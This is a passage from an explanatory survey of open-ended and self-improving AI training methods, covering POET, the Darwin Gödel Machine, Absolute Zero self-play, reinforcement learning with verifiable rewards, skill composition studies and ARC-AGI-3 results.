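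They also needed a way to recognise a new kind of challenge without describing it in terms of stumps and gaps, so they compared how the walkers ranked on different courses. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and may come last on flat ground but first among high stumps. Two courses that produce different rankings probably require different skills, whatever the courses look like. This measure needs no knowledge of the particular world, though it took about 80% more computation than the hand-made one on the original courses.

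In this version, too, direct training and a gradual hand-made curriculum solved some early courses but did much worse than POET on later ones, given the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues still expected the improved system to run out of challenges eventually, because a walker can do only a limited range of things on an obstacle course. The designers also fixed the walker's body, the physics and the reward for moving forward. A richer world could support more skills, as XLand did for AdA, but POET cannot reward a skill that is never useful in its world.

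### Clune's proposal

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, places POET in a larger plan. Most researchers, he observes, are trying to discover the parts of intelligence one at a time, in the hope that somebody will eventually fit dozens or hundreds of them together. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would learn as much as possible of the design. It has three parts, which he calls pillars:

- searching for network architectures automatically;
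- learning the learning algorithms themselves;
- generating effective learning environments.

AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL belong to the second pillar. POET was an early step towards the third, which Clune considers the least studied and probably the hardest.

Clune pursues this approach partly because learned features replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision, and he expects the same to happen to the machinery of learning. He also argues that it is the only approach we know can work, because evolution has already produced general intelligence from simple beginnings. But evolution needed what he calls unfathomable amounts of computation, and the anthropic objection applies here too. Evolution's example also doesn't settle whether the approach can work with a practical amount of computation. Clune thinks his approach is more likely than the manual one to produce general intelligence first,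 but describes his uncertainty as high.

The plan still needs intermediate skills and relies on the third pillar to find them, but somebody has to decide what makes an environment worth generating. POET required each course to be new and neither too easy nor too hard. Plenty of pointless tasks also meet those criteria, such as memorising ever longer lists of random numbers.

### An archive of programs

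Keeping old solutions as starting points also works for programs that rewrite themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The agent studies records of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes an improvement to itself and writes the code for it. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

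After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench problems, which involve fixing faults in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. Part of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the problems used for selection, though the rest carried over. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development.

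Zhang and colleagues tested the archive by removing it, so that each new agent had to build on the latest working version. This system did worse on both tests, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. With the archive, the line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench included two drops in performance, like the harmful mutations on the way to EQU in Avida. In another comparison, the agents that made the changes stayed the same themselves, and progress soon tapered off.

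The search did not start from nothing, because the language model that wrote the code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had already learned programming from human text. The search improved the tools and procedures around the model, for example by letting an agent view part of a file or make several attempts and choose the best, but it never changed the model's weights. These improvements also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19% for the first agent. People wrote the test problems, but the agents chose their own intermediate tasks by deciding which improvement to make next.

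The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. That is plausible when the improvements are code, but a good programmer may be poor at deciding what to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one response, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent's promise by its whole line of descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 successor called Hyperagents also makes the procedure for producing changes editable, with gains in more than one domain. Hyperagents also relies on a pretrained language model.

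### Whether the route shapes the result

Intermediate tasks can make a hard skill reachable. Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that these tasks may also affect how well a network organises what it knows. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective by gradient descent tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, which split a single idea, such as symmetry, among unconnected parts of the network and mix together things that should be independent.

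Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks of the same design to draw the same pictures. The two sets of pictures looked nearly identical, but changing individual weights affected them differently. In the network that had evolved to draw a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth. In the network trained to draw the same skull, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense.

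Ordinary test scores would not show this difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains, in a theoretical discussion of the hypothesis, that two networks can agree on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention. If the difference also occurs in large models, a system that learned through a long series of intermediate tasks might adapt better to new tasks than a system with the same score that learned without such a series.

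A few pictures are limited evidence for that conclusion. The two groups of networks also differed in ways other than the search method. Picbreeder's networks grew gradually from simple beginnings, and human visitors selected them. People may have preferred pictures that varied in sensible ways, such as skulls with movable mouths, which would favour well-organised networks directly. One could separate these explanations by training a network with gradient descent on each ancestor of the skull in turn. If that produced an orderly network, the order would be due to the intermediate pictures rather than to the absence of a goal.

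### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue for using trial and error much more widely in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect learning from human data to run into limits, because imitation alone can't produce knowledge that people don't yet have. In their proposal, agents would learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and people would help decide which measurements matter.

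One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This supports their claim that experience can take a system well beyond its human data, but AlphaProof still needed human data to start. They also acknowledge that earlier systems trained in simulation, including AlphaZero, did not progress from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world.

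Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing this kind of learning from experience. One objection is that if the experience comes from simulations, someone must design them. AlphaZero played more than 1,300 games of chess a second for nine hours, which was possible only because the rules of chess fit into a short program. An agent that depended on monthly exam results would get only twelve a year from each student. Simulating the students would be faster, but the agent could then learn only what the simulation's designers or data had captured about how students learn.

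The objection is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer exactly and one simple set of rules allows endless new problems. It is stronger for skills that involve people or the physical world. POET's method could generate situations in such a simulation, and a learned model could supply some of its rules, but that model needs data. If the data come from recordings of human behaviour, the system is no longer learning without human data. If they come from the agent's own actions in the real world, the agent can learn only as fast as the world responds.

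## Self-improvement that starts from a pretrained language model

Most recent work on learning by trial and error in mathematics and programming starts from a base model, which is a language model trained on text but not yet with reinforcement learning. Some of these methods are called "zero data", but the label applies only to the training that comes after the training on text.

### Rewards for checkable answers

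In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model receives a problem x and writes a response y, which contains its reasoning and an answer. A program then gives a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics the program compares the answer with a known one, and for code it runs tests. Training changes the weights in the direction

(r − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

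where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to its response and b is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. Responses that beat the baseline become more likely and the others less likely.

The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If all eight attempts fail, r and b are both zero, so the weights don't change. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight, while a model that solves it once in a million attempts has almost no chance. Karpathy's early web agent had the same trouble when it typed and clicked at random.

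In 2025 the AI company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. Researchers call this the "zero" setting, although people still supply the problems and the correct answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human-supplied problems and answers as well.

### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

Their system uses one language model both to set problems and to solve them. Each problem concerns a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1, so the input 3 gives 10. The system can hide any of the three parts:

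- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 10.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find a suitable input. Both 3 and −3 are right.
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on further pairs.

A round of training goes as follows:

1. The model reads a few earlier problems from a store and writes a new program with an input, under an instruction to make it different from the examples. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
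2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise Python's output becomes the correct answer, and the problem joins the store.
3. The model tries to solve the new problems, and Python checks its answers.
4. The model earns 1 for a correct solution. For setting a problem it earns 1 − s, where s is the share of several attempts that succeed, but nothing if s is 0 or 1. Badly formatted responses lose points.
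5. Reinforcement learning updates the one set of weights for both roles, with a separate baseline for each role and type of problem.

A problem the model solves in one attempt out of eight therefore gets a reward of 0.875, while one it solves in four out of eight gets 0.5. POET similarly kept only obstacle courses that were neither too easy nor too hard. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed the reward to be highest for problems the model solved half the time, but this lowered the final accuracy by 2%. They also found that the model's problems became harder as training went on, so the system produced something like a curriculum.

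Zhao and colleagues took a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code and raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size in the "zero" setting scored 48.6, after training on 57,000 problems that people had collected. The mathematics score improved most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model practised only on problems about programs. Such practice can teach a model to work carefully through several steps, but it is unlikely to have taught the mathematical facts in the tests, which the model had probably already seen in its training text.

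The "zero" does not count what the model had already learned from human writing. Before the first round, it could write Python, follow instructions and explain its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues gave it a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that it could have started without one. This shows how much the base model contributes, because a network with random weights would rarely have written a program that ran. Cowsik and colleagues, who started from random weights, had to use a language in which every string of symbols is a valid program.

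Even the ability to set useful problems came largely from the base model. When Zhao and colleagues did not reward the general-purpose 7-billion-weight model for setting good problems, its final average fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when the model could not see earlier problems while writing new ones.

### How much depends on the base model

The same procedure helped some base models far more than others.

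| Base model | Average before | Average after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The last three models started with almost the same average but gained different amounts, so a model's initial score is a poor predictor of how much it will gain. Larger models and models with more training on code gained more, but the table doesn't show which of their abilities led to the larger gains.

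In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found some of those abilities by experiment. They trained two models with about 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number puzzle Countdown. For example, a player asked to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did badly at first. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

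Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and to abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. Gandhi and colleagues then briefly trained Llama on sample solutions that showed these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. After that, reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond. Samples with wrong answers worked just as well as samples with right ones if they showed the same habits. Samples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the benefit didn't come from learning to write longer responses.

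Checking and backtracking are thus base skills that let a model learn more from its rewards. Gandhi and colleagues also gave Llama these skills by continuing its pretraining on mathematical web pages selected because they contained examples of both, which suggests that the difference between the two models came from their pretraining text. The experiment covers only two small models, one puzzle and a short training run, so it can't show that Llama would never have developed these skills on its own.

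Training on games has produced similar results. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points, but the comparison is uneven because that model had already been trained further after pretraining.

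The work on these games tested whether a learner needs opponents that improve with it. Training against fixed opponents failed because the model learned to exploit their habits, while self-play kept improving it. Self-play also did better than imitating 25,000 games by a larger model, which raised the average to 39.7%. So for these models and this amount of training, the changing opponent was close to necessary. But a model could learn from the games to analyze cases carefully or weigh probabilities only if it could already read the rules and reason in words.

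*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later used a language model to write 26 more games. It first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing these games. The smaller model's average on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model. Imitating Qwen3-32B on ordinary reasoning problems instead gave an average of 60.8, so the new games account for perhaps two points of the first stage's gain.

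### Learning facts that the base model lacks

All these systems make better use of knowledge that the base model already has. In *SE-BENCH* (2026), Yuan, Jin and colleagues test whether self-improvement can also add new knowledge. They gave meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a common Python library, so that the function for an average became "kocito". Models could read the documentation during training but not during the test. The tasks are easy, but impossible to solve without remembering the new names. With the ordinary NumPy names, a model with 8 billion weights could solve more than 90% of them.

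Absolute Zero scored 0.0% with all three model sizes that Yuan and colleagues tried, and ordinary reinforcement learning also scored zero. When the 8-billion-weight model was trained to imitate successful solutions with the documentation removed, it solved 39.6% of the tasks that needed one function. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 54.4%, so it became useful once the model had some of the knowledge.

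Yuan and colleagues trace the failure to two features of the training method. The first is clipping, which stops an update from moving a word's probability far from its old value. If the limit is 20% and a name has a probability of one in a million, the update stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2 in a million. The second is that the method lowers the probability of failed responses, which may contain some correct names. Both features belong to the learning rule rather than to self-play. Models did learn new names when Yuan and colleagues trained them to imitate their own solutions to problems they had written themselves, with neither the problems nor the solutions checked.

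The score of zero is less damaging to Absolute Zero's main claim than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues set out to improve reasoning, and reasoning could not reveal the new names, which are arbitrary. But a system that keeps learning in a changing world has to retain facts like these, and this test shows that it needs a suitable way of storing answers as well as a good way of inventing problems.

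### Sharpening or adding abilities

Even improvements in reasoning may not be new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts and then, after training, nine times in ten has become much more useful, but it could already solve the problem. Researchers try to separate the two cases with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

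1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero. The average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using several families of models and tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of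 the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and may narrow the range of problems it can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend that range.

A base model with hundreds of attempts can guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The pattern also appeared in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

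Later results partly agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-weight model raised its success with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but reduced its success within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem. Chae and colleagues, who tested only models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, found the same pattern for Absolute Zero, but the drop with many attempts was not statistically significant. Self-play may preserve more of the range of problems a model can solve than training on a fixed set does, possibly because its problems keep changing.

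Chae and colleagues also argue in theory that self-play can't produce solutions to which the base model gave no probability. But a language model normally gives every string of words some probability, however small, so this limit is weaker than it looks. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would eventually find any solution. The important question is whether training can turn a solution that would take a trillion attempts into one that takes ten. A test with a few hundred attempts can't show whether the base model would need a trillion attempts or would never succeed.

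*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a way past the apparent limit. The method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability, provides teacher guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Success within 256 attempts rose for models from three families. This supports the value of well-placed intermediate help. It doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' account of what reinforcement learning does alone, because the new ideas came from the teacher.

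### Combining known skills

New abilities can also come from combining old ones, as EQU did in Avida. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a result by Lifan Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine simple skills it already had. Its own experiments used chains of small calculations, where each result is needed for the next calculation. A model that had seen worked examples of two-part chains improved substantially when trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts, but a model that could do each calculation on its own and had seen no chains didn't improve at all.

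Removing the two-part examples stopped progress, so the intermediate skill they taught was necessary, at least within that training run. This is probably because reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, and without that skill a model almost never solves longer problems. If a model that has never linked two calculations does so correctly by chance once in 100 attempts, it will complete a five-part chain, which has four links, about once in 100 million attempts. If practice raises its success rate to 80% per link, it will complete the same chain 41% of the time.

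Other studies fit this explanation reasonably well. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each mathematical skill in a pair. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on existing problems joined in pairs and tested them on problems joined in threes. The table compares the results with those from reinforcement learning on single problems.

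| Weights in the model | Trained on single problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds the same asymmetry. Models that practice combined tasks also improve at the separate skills, but practicing only the separate skills may not prepare them for combined tasks. A designer who breaks a hard ability into parts and trains each one may therefore leave out the most important step, which is practice at combining them.

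The form of the combination matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, models produced solutions with more numbers than in training and with new tree shapes. They learned balanced trees, which split the work evenly, before deeper, lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable on trees that leaned to the right. The rate of success within k attempts wouldn't reveal any of this, because it counts solved problems regardless of how the solutions are built.

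These results blur the distinction between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones. A model that almost never solved five-part chains and now solves them reliably has, for practical purposes, gained an ability, even though it learned all the parts in earlier training. There is much weaker evidence that models learn strategies that aren't combinations of familiar ones.

### When no program can check the answer

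Most human skills, such as giving advice or writing a clear letter, have no test that a computer can run. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the test with hints. One model writes a question q and a hint h. A second model answers the question without the hint, producing tokens a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>T</sub>, and the first model's reward is based on

δ = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> [log p(a<sub>t</sub> | q, a<sub>&lt;t</sub>) − log p(a<sub>t</sub> | q, h, a<sub>&lt;t</sub>)]

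This number is large if the second model assigns a much lower probability to its own first answer after seeing the hint. The second model then learns to prefer the answers it gives with hints to those it gives without them. Huang and colleagues report gains of 3.74 points on an instruction-following test and 5.21 points on a mathematics competition.

A misleading hint can also change a model's answer, so a large δ doesn't prove that the hinted answer is better. Huang and colleagues leave out the pairs of answers with the largest δ, and their theoretical guarantee assumes that the remaining hinted answers are usually improvements. Whether they are depends on the base model's existing judgement.

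*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a third model as a judge alongside the other two. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it, rather than from its own judgments. For instance, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller questions should usually be better than one written in a single attempt. The system improved through at least ten rounds, whereas two earlier methods, including G-Zero, got worse after two rounds. J-Zero is also labelled "zero data", but its judge starts as a reward model that other researchers had already trained to score answers.

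### The market in training environments

AI companies train their leading models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, and buy some of the task environments from specialist firms. An environment might imitate a web shop or a spreadsheet program, set the agent a goal and check whether it succeeds. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

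Patel argued in December 2025 that this spending is a reason to doubt that general AI is close. People don't need separate training for every program they might use at work. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he reasoned, there is little point in teaching them each program beforehand, and if they won't, they lack an important part of general intelligence.

The purchases alone can't settle this. Teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it at work, even if each copy could. Companies may also hope that enough varied tasks will produce a broader ability to learn, as Raventós and colleagues saw when they increased the number of regression tasks. Li and colleagues cite findings that adding environments improves performance on unfamiliar tasks more reliably than extra computation on a fixed set. Transfer in GameSmith also grew with the number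 of families of games. Patel's argument would be strongest if models improved only on the kinds of task that companies bought. Either way, people are still supplying intermediate tasks on a large scale.

### Games without instructions

Tests on unfamiliar tasks give more direct evidence about this argument than spending does. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to explore, work out the goal, predict the effects of its actions and plan a way to win. People can solve all the games, but the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50% at the release in March 2026.

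In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, received two very different scores under two set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both.

| Set-up | What the model keeps between requests | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning in a hidden form, with long histories compressed | High | 99.9% | $19,000 |

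Both scores came from the same model, so the gap between them does not show progress over time. The most likely cause is a difference in what the agent's memory keeps. If an agent discovers early in a game that one kind of tile blocks its path, the Standard set-up keeps that discovery only if the agent wrote it down, whereas the Provider Adapter also preserves the reasoning that led to it. Reasoning effort also differed, but the higher score came with the lower effort.

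The Standard score is better for comparing models because it doesn't depend on one company's special features. The higher score is a better measure of what Astra can do with good support, and human players also keep their memories from one move to the next. Both scores are far above 0.50%, so the claim that language models can't learn an unfamiliar game without instructions is out of date.

Chollet's definition of intelligence would need to account for how much practice Astra had on similar games, which neither score measures. If its training included thousands of small games with hidden rules, its success would resemble AdA's in XLand, where broad practice produced fast learning within a family of tasks. If its training included no such games, the result would be much stronger evidence of general learning. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know the training tasks or retrain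 Astra without the similar ones.
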